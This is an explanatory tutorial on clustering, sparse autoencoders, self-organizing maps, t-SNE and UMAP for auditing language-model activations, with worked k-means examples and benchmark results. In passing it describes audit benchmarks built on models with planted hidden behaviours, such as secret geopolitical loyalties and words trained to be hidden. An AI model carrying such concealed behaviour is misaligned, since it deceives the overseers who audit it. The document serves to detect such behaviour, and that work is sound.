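# Clustering and sparse dictionary learning as tools for auditing the internals of AI models

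## Looking for unexpected structure in a model's activations

Clustering and sparse dictionary learning are methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data. Clustering sorts data points into groups of similar ones. Sparse dictionary learning represents each data point as a sum of a few building blocks from a large set learned from the same data. Both are decades old. Researchers now apply them to the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and one purpose is auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems "for hidden or unintended behaviors".

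Auditors can learn a good deal by questioning a model and reading what it writes. This may not remain enough, because newer models work out more of a problem without writing down the steps (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's employer, Anthropic, found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. An auditor with access to the model's internals can still record the activations produced during this unwritten reasoning.

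### What an activation is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer updates the list for a token using the lists for earlier tokens, so after a few layers the numbers for the word "bank" differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) writes it as h(ℓ, j), a vector of d numbers for layer ℓ and position j. In large models, d is in the thousands. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 40,000 of these vectors.

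A vector of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, and "structure" means any regularity in how the points are arranged. In an example with invented numbers, an imaginary model has d = 3, and we record one layer's activations at the last token of each of four sentences.

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | (4, 0, 0) |
| Le chien dort | (4, 0, 3) |
| The bank is closed | (0, 4, 0) |
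| La banque est fermée | (0, 4, 3) |

The two dog sentences lie 3 units apart, and each is about 5.7 units from the bank sentence in its own language. Grouping the sentences by distance therefore gives two groups, one per subject. Translating a sentence from English to French adds 3 to the third number, whatever the subject, so the activations also have a direction for language. Activations can also form a curve. If the model read seven sentences naming the days of the week, their activations might form a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. Dividing the ring into groups would lose the order of the days, and no straight line passes through all seven points.

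Subject, language and weekday would be features of this imaginary model, which are properties of the input or context that the model represents, whether or not any method finds them.

### Targeted checks and open-ended audits

An auditor who already knows which problem to look for can run a targeted check and does not need to search for groups or directions. For example, to test whether a model recognises requests for malware, the auditor collects texts with and without such requests, labels them, records the model's activations on each text, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two sets.

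An open-ended audit begins without a named problem, so there is nothing to label. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish targeted tasks, which take a concept as input, from searches for unknowns, which produce concepts as output. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher could not have specified it beforehand, even if it is entirely familiar once somebody points to it.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples are hard to beat when an auditor already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary by rebuilding activations from a few active elements, did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues explain that a reconstruction holds less information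 than the original. But all of these classifiers needed labels, and an auditor cannot label examples of a problem nobody has thought of. Unsupervised methods don't need labels, so they can at least propose candidates for such problems.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found the same split when working with individual neurons. Neurons chosen without labelled training data usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a narrower set of data. Auditors can also run open-ended audits without looking inside the model. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that only prompted the model in varied ways did best.

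### From a pile of text to a tested suspicion

Most unsupervised audits of activations follow the same steps, whichever algorithm they use. The auditor first chooses the model's inputs, the layer to record, and the tokens at which to record it. Auditors often choose middle layers because they expect representations to be richest there. Some audits record activations at every token, while others record only the last token of a prompt or the first few.

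The next step is to collect the activations and normalise them. Raw activations differ in length, and a few very long vectors can dominate distance calculations. A common remedy is to subtract the mean activation and rescale each vector to length one. Rescaling discards any information that length carried, such as how strongly a property was present.

The algorithm then reduces millions of vectors to a list of units. With k-means the units are clusters, each summarised by its centroid, the mean of its members. With an SAE they are dictionary elements, each a direction. A standard measure of how much survives the reduction is explained variance:

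explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the method's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the mean of all activations. In the example with four sentences, the mean is (2, 2, 1.5), and the squared distances from it add up to 41. If each activation is replaced by the centroid of its subject group, (4, 0, 1.5) or (0, 4, 1.5), the squared errors add up to 9. The two clusters therefore explain 1 − 9/41, or 78%, of the variance, but the reconstructions no longer show which language each sentence is in. A method can score high and still completely lose a property, which may be the one the auditor needs.

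Each unit is an unlabeled vector, so a researcher has to work out what it represents. For an SAE element, the basic approach described by Peng and colleagues is to show a language model texts that activate the element strongly alongside texts that activate it weakly, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. To check the answer, a language model marks which new texts contain the proposed concept, and the researcher measures how well those marks agree with the element's actual activations. For a cluster, the texts nearest the centroid can serve as the strongly activating texts.

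A dictionary can have more than 100,000 elements, too many to read through, so the auditor ranks them, for example by how much more active each one is in the audited model than in an earlier version, or by how well it predicts an outcome of interest. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model score whether the elements active at a token shared a theme, and they discarded the tokens that scored low. Any such rule reintroduces some of the auditor's expectations, because the auditor may never examine the elements it ranks low.

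Last, the auditor changes the activation and checks how the model's behaviour changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a model that acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added a suspect vector to its activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model replied about coffee for cat lovers. This shows that the vector can affect the model's output, but removing a vector gives stronger evidence that the model relies on it. In the same study, removal made the fine-tuned models worse on their own training data and better on unrelated text.

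Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that activations carry some information about the feature. The higher levels are, in order, reading its value accurately, recovering its direction, replacing activations with their reconstruction without disturbing the model, changing behaviour through the claimed pathway, and predicting behaviour in cases not used to build the explanation. A plausible label based on a handful of examples ranks near the bottom.

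### What the inputs leave out

An auditor can find only the structure that the chosen texts activate. For example, a model might favour one country, but only in answers about trade disputes. If the auditor feeds it recipes and computer code, the computation behind the favouritism may never run. The activations would then contain no trace of it, so no cluster or dictionary element could represent it. The benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues contains similar planted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, which may surface only in particular contexts. Its SAE tool takes activations from 50 generic prompts at a single layer, so a failure to find a behaviour with that tool is weak evidence against dictionaries in general.

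A behaviour sometimes leaves a trace in a model's activations even when nothing has triggered it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaging the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples. An AI agent given an analysis of these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only prompt the models. However, the comparison needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that the trace may be a form of overfitting to training data with a single theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, so an auditor should not count on finding one in a broadly trained model.

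The choice of inputs also affects which units are learned. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on randomly sampled activations with SAEs trained on activations selected for diversity. Random sampling better preserved reconstruction and the results of interventions. The diverse selection contained more unusually long activation vectors and often produced units that were easier to label automatically.

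### Superposition

Activations are hard to reduce to units because a single number in an activation often doesn't stand for one property. In some layers, each number is the output of a neuron, one of the network's basic computing elements, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

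In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it represented more than two by using directions that weren't perpendicular, which caused some interference between features.

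Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case. Two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that only the first feature is on, a negative h means that only the second is, and zero is read as neither. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel, which has probability p², or one input in 400 at p = 0.05. At that p, it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95%. A decoder that can only scale and shift h never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that a feature is absent.

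Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would generalise from toy models to real networks, and the question is still disputed in late 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its classic examples. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.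 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

If neurons are this legible, an auditor can study those layers neuron by neuron, without training a dictionary. Superposition would probably remain in the activation that passes from layer to layer, though. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to that activation, and a large model has far more neurons across its layers than the activation has dimensions, so many of the vectors have to overlap.

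### Two lineages

Clustering was used to study neural networks as early as 1990, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary had a code unrelated to the others, so the codes contained no information about which words were alike, such as "cat" and "dog". After training, Elman recorded the 150 numbers in the network's hidden layer at each of 27,354 words, averaged them for each vocabulary word, and joined the nearest averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, verbs that need a direct object from those that do not, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Elman warned that averaging over contexts could group words of the same class even in a network that had learned nothing, because such words follow similar words. *Finding Linguistic Structure with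 Recurrent Neural Networks* later reported that many different ways of clustering gave similar groups, and that these groups appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences, which suggests that a cluster can reflect the text as much as the model.

Sparse dictionaries came from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns. Their algorithm minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grew when many patterns were active at once. It learned 192 patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels, most of them short oriented edges much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to, and the reconstructions explained 90% of the variance. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images made from known components,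 some of them overlapping, and it recovered the components. Nobody can repeat that check on a large language model, because its true features are unknown. Their next paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more elements than the data has dimensions, as superposition predicts.

### Four questions for each method

To choose among these methods, one needs to know each one's inductive bias, the assumption it makes about the shape of the data before seeing any. K-means assumes that the data form compact groups, while dictionary learning assumes that each data point is a sum of a few directions. These assumptions vary even within one family of methods. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that different SAE designs recover different concepts from the same data, so they are not interchangeable.

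A method can also miss structure that is present or report structure that is absent. The two clusters of dog and bank sentences, for example, missed the difference in language. To check for the second error, researchers use null tests, in which they run the method where the structure is absent and see whether it still reports it. Shi and colleagues cite a similar test, in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

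Repeated runs can also give different results, because many of these algorithms start from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 elements trained on the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the elements were shared across seeds. An auditor who ran it once could have missed an element that would have appeared in a second run.

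Researchers can score an auditing method on models with planted behaviours because they know in advance what it should find. But they usually plant these behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. Success on these models may therefore overstate how well the method would find faults that nobody planted.

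## Clustering activations with k-means and related methods

K-means divides activations into k clusters, with k fixed in advance. It looks for the division that keeps activations as close as possible to the centroids of their clusters. The quantity to minimise is

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

where xᵢ is the i-th activation, c(i) is its cluster and μ₍c(i)₎ is that cluster's centroid. This is the squared reconstruction error from the formula for explained variance, so for a given k the division with the lowest J also explains the most variance.

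Trying every division is hopeless. Six points can form two clusters in 31 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each extra point. The usual shortcut is Lloyd's algorithm, which begins with k guesses for the centroids and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, because the first assigns each point to its nearest centroid and the second moves each centroid to the mean of its points, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to them. The algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

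### One iteration by hand

Take six points in the plane, with k = 2 and starting centroids at the first and third points, (0, 0) and (3, 0).

| Point | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (3, 0) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | cluster 1 |
| B (0, 3) | 9 | 18 | cluster 1 |
| C (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | cluster 2 |
| D (6, 3) | 45 | 18 | cluster 2 |
| E (6, 6) | 72 | 45 | cluster 2 |
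| F (9, 3) | 90 | 45 | cluster 2 |

Adding the smaller distance from each row gives J = 117. In the second step, the centroid of cluster 1 moves to the mean of A and B, (0, 1.5), and the centroid of cluster 2 moves to the mean of the other four points, (6, 3). These moves reduce J to 40.5.

In the next iteration, C is closer to (0, 1.5) than to (6, 3), so it changes cluster. The centroids move to (1, 1) and (7, 4), and J falls to 24. No point changes cluster after that. The two clusters explain 74% of the variance.

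### Starting points

Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at a poor division. For example, the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1) are the corners of a wide rectangle. If the starting centroids are the two left-hand corners, the algorithm groups the bottom corners together and the top corners together, then stops with J = 16. Grouping the left corners together and the right corners together gives J = 1.

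One remedy is to run the algorithm several times from different random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Another is k-means++, which spreads out the starting points. It picks the first at random from the data, then picks each further one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest point already picked. In the rectangle, k-means++ puts two starting points on the same short side one time in 34, compared with one time in three when both are chosen purely at random. For any data, the J it produces is guaranteed to be, on average, at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible value. This bound is loose, at about 71 times the best value for k = 1,000. People often combine k-means++ with restarts.

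### Choosing k

Minimizing J cannot determine k, because the lowest achievable J keeps falling as k grows. For the six points above, it is 91.5 with one cluster, 24 with two, 16.5 with three and zero with six. The elbow method plots these values against k and picks the k where the curve bends, which here is clearly two. The silhouette method gives each point the score (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. It then selects the k with the highest average score.

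Language-model activations may not have such a clear bend. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried both methods and found neither reliable. They chose 1,000 clusters to avoid having many with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five distinct words. A number chosen this way reflects how much detail a reader wants and is not a count of the categories in the model.

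### A preference for compact, round groups

K-means treats distance the same way in every direction, and the boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centroids. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) describes this as an assumption that clusters are nearly spherical and balanced in size. K-means may therefore split a long, thin group into several clusters. It can also assign some of a broad group's points to a narrow neighbour. For example, if one group spreads from 0 to 10 along a line and another sits tightly around 12, centroids at 5 and 12 put the boundary at 8.5, and the points between 8.5 and 10 go to the wrong cluster.

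Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN look for crowded regions of any shape and can leave isolated points out of every cluster. They need a lot of computation, so *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which used HDBSCAN on language-model activations, had to stop at roughly 100,000 tokens. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) chose k-means for its speed, while acknowledging that it may miss irregular boundaries.

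### Why activations need preparation

Subtracting the mean activation before rescaling removes any large offset that all activations share. Without this centring, the offset would make all the activations point in nearly the same direction. For example, (100, 3) and (100, −3) are only about 3 degrees apart, but after subtracting their mean, (100, 0), they point in opposite directions. Centring doesn't change the straight-line distance between activations that haven't been rescaled, because it shifts them all by the same amount. It does affect the distance between activations rescaled to length one, because the square of that distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them.

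A few oversized dimensions can also dominate the clustering. Suppose one dimension typically differs by 50 between two tokens, while 1,000 others differ by 1 each. The single dimension then contributes 2,500 of the 3,500 units of squared distance, or 71%, and largely determines the clusters. If an oversized dimension has nearly the same value at every token, centring removes it. If it varies, dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation reduces its influence, but risks magnifying dimensions that contain mostly noise. Rescaling whole vectors to length one doesn't help, because it scales every dimension of a vector by the same factor.

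### Hierarchical clustering of language models

Much of the earlier work on language models used hierarchical clustering, as Elman had in 1990. The agglomerative version begins with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Under Ward's criterion, it chooses the merger that increases J the least. For clusters with a and b members, the increase is

ΔJ = ab/(a + b) · ‖μₐ − μ_b‖²

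Merging the two final clusters of the six-point example would add (9/6) × 45 = 67.5 to J, bringing it back to 91.5, its value for a single cluster. The sequence of mergers forms a tree, which an analyst can cut at whichever level gives the desired number of clusters.

Dalvi and colleagues applied this method to BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. The method must store the distance between every pair of activations, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations. The researchers therefore cut a sample of about 5 million tokens of news text down to 210,000, partly by dropping words that occurred more than ten times. Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer and judged 243, or 87%, meaningful. The standard was generous because any relation between a cluster's words was enough, including a shared suffix.

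The clusters often did not match textbook categories. Only 30% matched a part of speech, even though a match required just 90% of a cluster's tokens to share a tag. BERT's activations separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for money, and the two clusters were neighbours in the tree. Another cluster grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not give the workers' gender. An open-ended audit is meant to find associations like this, but closeness alone does not show that BERT relies on the association to make predictions.

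### Larger data sets

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) tested whether k-means could replace hierarchical clustering. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, so that its last layers would reflect known categories, and counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95% of its words belonged to one category. They set k at 600 and restarted k-means ten times. On the same 245,000 words, 60% of the k-means clusters were aligned, compared with 48% of the hierarchical clusters.

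K-means could also process all 906,000 words in the data set, using under 14 gigabytes of memory, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 gigabytes for the smaller sample. With the full data, the aligned share rose to 68%, and the share of grammatical categories that at least one cluster captured rose from 60% to 76%. The amount of data also mattered for a larger model, Llama-2-7B. When Hawasly and colleagues halved its input data by removing very rare and very common words, the share of categories captured fell from 56% to 29%. All these scores measure agreement with categories that linguists already have, so they are weak evidence about a method's ability to find unfamiliar ones.

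K-means did less well on a different measure in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared it with hierarchical clustering and with a new method, which trains a small network to rebuild each activation from the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors. Three language models ranked the methods by how well their clusters fitted the studied model's answers on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The new method ranked best in eight of 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one.

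Yu and colleagues also removed each cluster's direction from the activation behind an answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. On film reviews, the change in a Llama model was 0.060 for the learned list, 0.041 for hierarchical clustering and 0.023 for k-means. In the older model RoBERTa, k-means produced a slightly larger change than both, at 0.499 against 0.493 and 0.484, so the ranking of methods depends on the model as well as the measure. K-means was much faster, handling 500,000 activations in about seven minutes, while hierarchical clustering took three and a half hours for 100,000.

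### A tree of clusters in Qwen2.5-7B

A tree of clusters can be built from the top down, which avoids comparing every pair of activations. A 2026 study posted on a research forum did this with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It ran k-means with k = 64 on a million centred and rescaled activations from layer 20, then split every cluster in two five times to reach 2,048 clusters. The study then used the tree to sort nearly 25 million activations from 50,000 documents.

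Many of the 64 top-level clusters were easy to name, including those for adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split first into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, the verb cluster split into two clusters that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be". At the finest level, several clusters contained the word "in", one for its use after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence.

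To measure coherence, the study gave a language model judge two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token marked. The real set held the 20 snippets closest to one cluster's centroid. The decoy set held one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Over 500 trials, the judge identified the real set about 97% of the time, and it did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. With elements from an SAE trained on the same layer, it succeeded about 79% of the time.

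The author points out that the snippets shown for clusters were selected much more strictly than those shown for SAE elements. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the 20 shown were the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 elements and, by the author's estimate, about 39 candidates for each, so the 20 shown were about half of them and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the average cluster would have about 5,000 candidates, so the finer tree doesn't remove the imbalance. The 18-point gap therefore cannot show that clusters are more coherent than SAE elements.

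A cluster built around a single word also passes the test easily, because twenty snippets with "in" marked obviously belong together, whatever the model represents about them. The study also changed activations, but it gives only two examples. In one, it replaced the last activation of the prompt "import java" with one pointing towards the centroid of a cluster for the token "org" in Java package names, and the model continued with an "org" package. In the other, it inserted the centroid of a cluster for sentence-final full stops partway through a sentence, which made the model begin a new one.

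### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning, introduced in May 2026, does not require a number of clusters in advance. It is a form of leader clustering, an algorithm from the 1970s that Hawasly and colleagues had used to shrink their data before hierarchical clustering. Each cluster, or region, forms around one observed activation, its exemplar. The procedure is as follows:

1. Centre and rescale a sample of activations, measure the distances between pairs and set a threshold at a chosen percentile, p. At p = 1, only 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold.
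2. Take further activations one at a time and prepare them in the same way. If an activation lies within the threshold of an existing exemplar, add it to a region and update that region's mean and member count.
3. If no exemplar is close enough, make the activation the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move.
4. Stop when a whole batch of activations produces no new region.

A finished dictionary places any new activation in the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away that is.

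With a threshold of 4 and ordinary distances, the six points from the k-means example give two regions if they arrive in alphabetical order. A becomes an exemplar, and B and C join it. D is too far from A, so it becomes the second exemplar, and E and F join it. If C, D and B arrive first, all three become exemplars, because each is more than 4 from the others. The result depends on the order of the data, which is one reason to compare repeated runs.

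The threshold replaces k as the setting that controls the number of regions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. The number also depends on the text. With the same percentile at layer 20, conversations produced 89 regions and computer code produced 42.

Because the exemplars are fixed, an auditor can read the text that produced each one and can sort the activations of two related models into the same regions. One audit compared models this way to find words that they had learned to hide. With the threshold, an activation far from all others gets its own region even if it occurs only once and is a meaningless outlier. K-means may instead absorb it into a large cluster, because one point adds little to J.

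The stopping rule limits this advantage. The published dictionaries for general text were built with batches of 16,384 activations. If one token in 100,000 would start a new region, about 85% of batches would contain no such token. Construction could easily stop before one appeared, and the finished dictionary would then assign it to the nearest existing region.

### The test on AxBench

The main comparison with SAEs uses *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well different methods detect and control concepts in a model. Its 500 concepts come from descriptions of SAE elements. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that express it and misleading texts that use a related word in another sense. Ordinary responses from the model under study are further negative examples. Each method scores every text, and its result is the AUROC, the probability that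 a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These are the average scores at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | What the labelled examples were for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE element whose description supplied the concept | Nothing | 0.755 |
| Best SAE element for the concept | Choosing the element | 0.911 |
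| Word counts | Training a classifier | 0.931 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Choosing the region | 0.937 |
| Supervised probe on the activations | Training a classifier | 0.946 |

Exemplar Partitioning builds its regions without labels, but the regions are unnamed, so matching one to a concept requires labelled examples. The fair comparison is therefore with the SAE score of 0.911, for which Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to find the best element. The 0.755 score also depends on how accurately the automatic descriptions match their elements. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to those descriptions, which often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract properties.

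Exemplar Partitioning reached its score with far less data than the SAE. Building one of its dictionaries for this layer, with 5,796 regions, took 3.6 million activations. Training the SAE took 4 billion, about 1,100 times as many. The saving in computation may differ from that ratio because the two methods do different work on each activation.

Exemplar Partitioning's result is harder to interpret because a classifier that only counts words, without access to the model's activations, came within 0.006 of it. Wu and colleagues explain that the classifier exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text, so a high score on these texts can come from tracking vocabulary. AxBench is also a targeted check, so it does not measure whether an auditor reading through thousands of regions would notice one that matters.

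## Self-organizing maps and two-dimensional embeddings

K-means returns its clusters in no particular order, so an auditor with thousands of them gets little help in deciding what to read next. A self-organizing map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, arranges clusters on a grid so that similar ones tend to sit side by side. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give each activation its own position on a flat plot. These maps let people survey a large collection of activations, but reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data.

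### How a self-organizing map learns

A self-organizing map consists of units at fixed positions on a grid. Each unit has a prototype, a vector with as many numbers as an activation. Training moves the prototypes and leaves the grid positions alone. *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions* (Ubukata, Notsu and Honda, 2026) gives the standard procedure:

1. Take one activation, x, and find the unit whose prototype is closest to it. This is the best-matching unit, b.
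2. Move the prototype of every unit j towards x, using the formula below.
3. Repeat with further activations while gradually reducing σ, the width of the neighbourhood.

wⱼ ← wⱼ + η · K(j, b) · (x − wⱼ), with K(j, b) = exp(−‖rⱼ − r_b‖² / 2σ²)

Here wⱼ is the prototype of unit j, rⱼ is its position on the grid, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. K equals 1 for the best-matching unit and falls towards zero with distance from that unit on the grid.

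Take three units in a row, one step apart, and let x = (8, 4), η = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Unit | Prototype | Squared distance to x | Steps from best match | K | New prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 80 | 2 | 0.14 | (0.54, 0.27) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 32 | 1 | 0.61 | (5.21, 1.21) |
| 3 | (8, 0) | 16 | 0 | 1 | (8, 2) |

Unit 3 is the best match and moves halfway to x. Unit 2 moves about 30% of the way because it sits next to unit 3 on the grid, and unit 1 moves about 7%. Over many activations, these updates give neighbouring units similar prototypes. The wide neighbourhood at the start of training sets the overall layout, and the narrow one at the end lets each unit specialise.

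At σ = 0.25, K is about 0.0003 for a unit one step from the best match, so in effect only the best match's prototype moves, by η(x − w). This is online k-means, which updates one centroid after each data point instead of after a full pass through the data. If η is 1/n for the nth point assigned to a unit, the unit's prototype is exactly the mean of the points assigned to it so far.

Quantization error and topographic error measure the quality of a finished map. Quantization error is the average distance between an activation and the prototype of its best-matching unit. In the example, the update reduced this distance for x from 4 to 2. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) defines topographic error as the share of inputs whose closest and second-closest prototypes belong to units that are not adjacent on the grid. For x, these are units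 3 and 2, which are adjacent, so x does not count as an error.

The two goals, fitting the data closely and preserving neighbourhoods, can conflict because pulling a unit towards its neighbours' data can move it away from its own. When Ubukata and colleagues compared four mapping methods on a saddle-shaped surface, the one that best preserved neighbourhoods had the highest quantization error. They also point out that the standard update does not generally minimise any single smooth function. An auditor therefore has no equivalent of J, the quantity k-means minimises, for choosing the best of several runs.

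### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, dispensed with the grid. Their method converts the distances between activations into similarities, does the same for positions on the map, and moves the positions until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible. For n activations, the similarities in the data are

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ₍k≠i₎ exp(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖² / 2σᵢ²)

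p(i, j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. If yᵢ is the position of activation i on the map, the similarities there are

q(i, j) = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ₍k≠l₎ (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

and t-SNE minimises

C = Σ₍i≠j₎ p(i, j) · log[p(i, j) / q(i, j)]

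This objective mostly keeps close neighbours together. If two activations are close, with p = 0.01, but the map puts them far apart, with q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.046, to C. If the map instead puts two distant activations close together, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. The second mistake still raises C indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others, but it raises C by less than the first.

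Distances between groups are much less informative. With σᵢ = 1, an activation 10 units away enters the formula as e⁻⁵⁰ and one 20 units away as e⁻²⁰⁰. Both values are practically zero, so they give t-SNE almost no information about which of two distant groups is farther away.

The map also loses information about a group's size and density. If every distance inside an isolated group grows tenfold, each σᵢ also grows tenfold and the similarities stay the same. A tight group can therefore look as large on the map as a loose one ten times as wide.

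### UMAP

UMAP also starts from each point's nearest neighbours, but it minimises a different quantity:

C = Σ [v · log(v/w) + (1 − v) · log((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

For each pair of activations, UMAP compares the strength of their link in the data with its strength on the map, both between 0 and 1. It scores each pair separately, whereas t-SNE expresses similarities as shares of a total. One part of UMAP's loss function directly penalises placing unlinked activations close together. UMAP estimates this part from a random sample of pairs, which helps make it fast.

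Accounts differ on how well UMAP preserves global structure, the large-scale layout of the data. Waggoner (2021), in *Modern Dimension Reduction*, credits UMAP with balancing local and global structure. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, warn that it does not preserve global structure and that it makes data look roughly evenly dense when they are not.

The way UMAP computes v supports the warning about density. UMAP measures each point's distances relative to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has full strength. An activation far from all others therefore still has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour, and the map may place it at the edge of that neighbour's group. This could hide an outlier that an auditor would want to investigate.

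### Why flat maps tear and fold

Some distortion is unavoidable with any algorithm because two dimensions have too little room. The same problem arises when two dimensions have to fit into one. Nine points in a square of three rows and three columns have 12 adjacent pairs, but nine points in a line have only eight, so moving the points from the square to a line separates at least four pairs that were adjacent. If the line snakes along the rows, the first point in the top row ends up five steps from the point directly below it.

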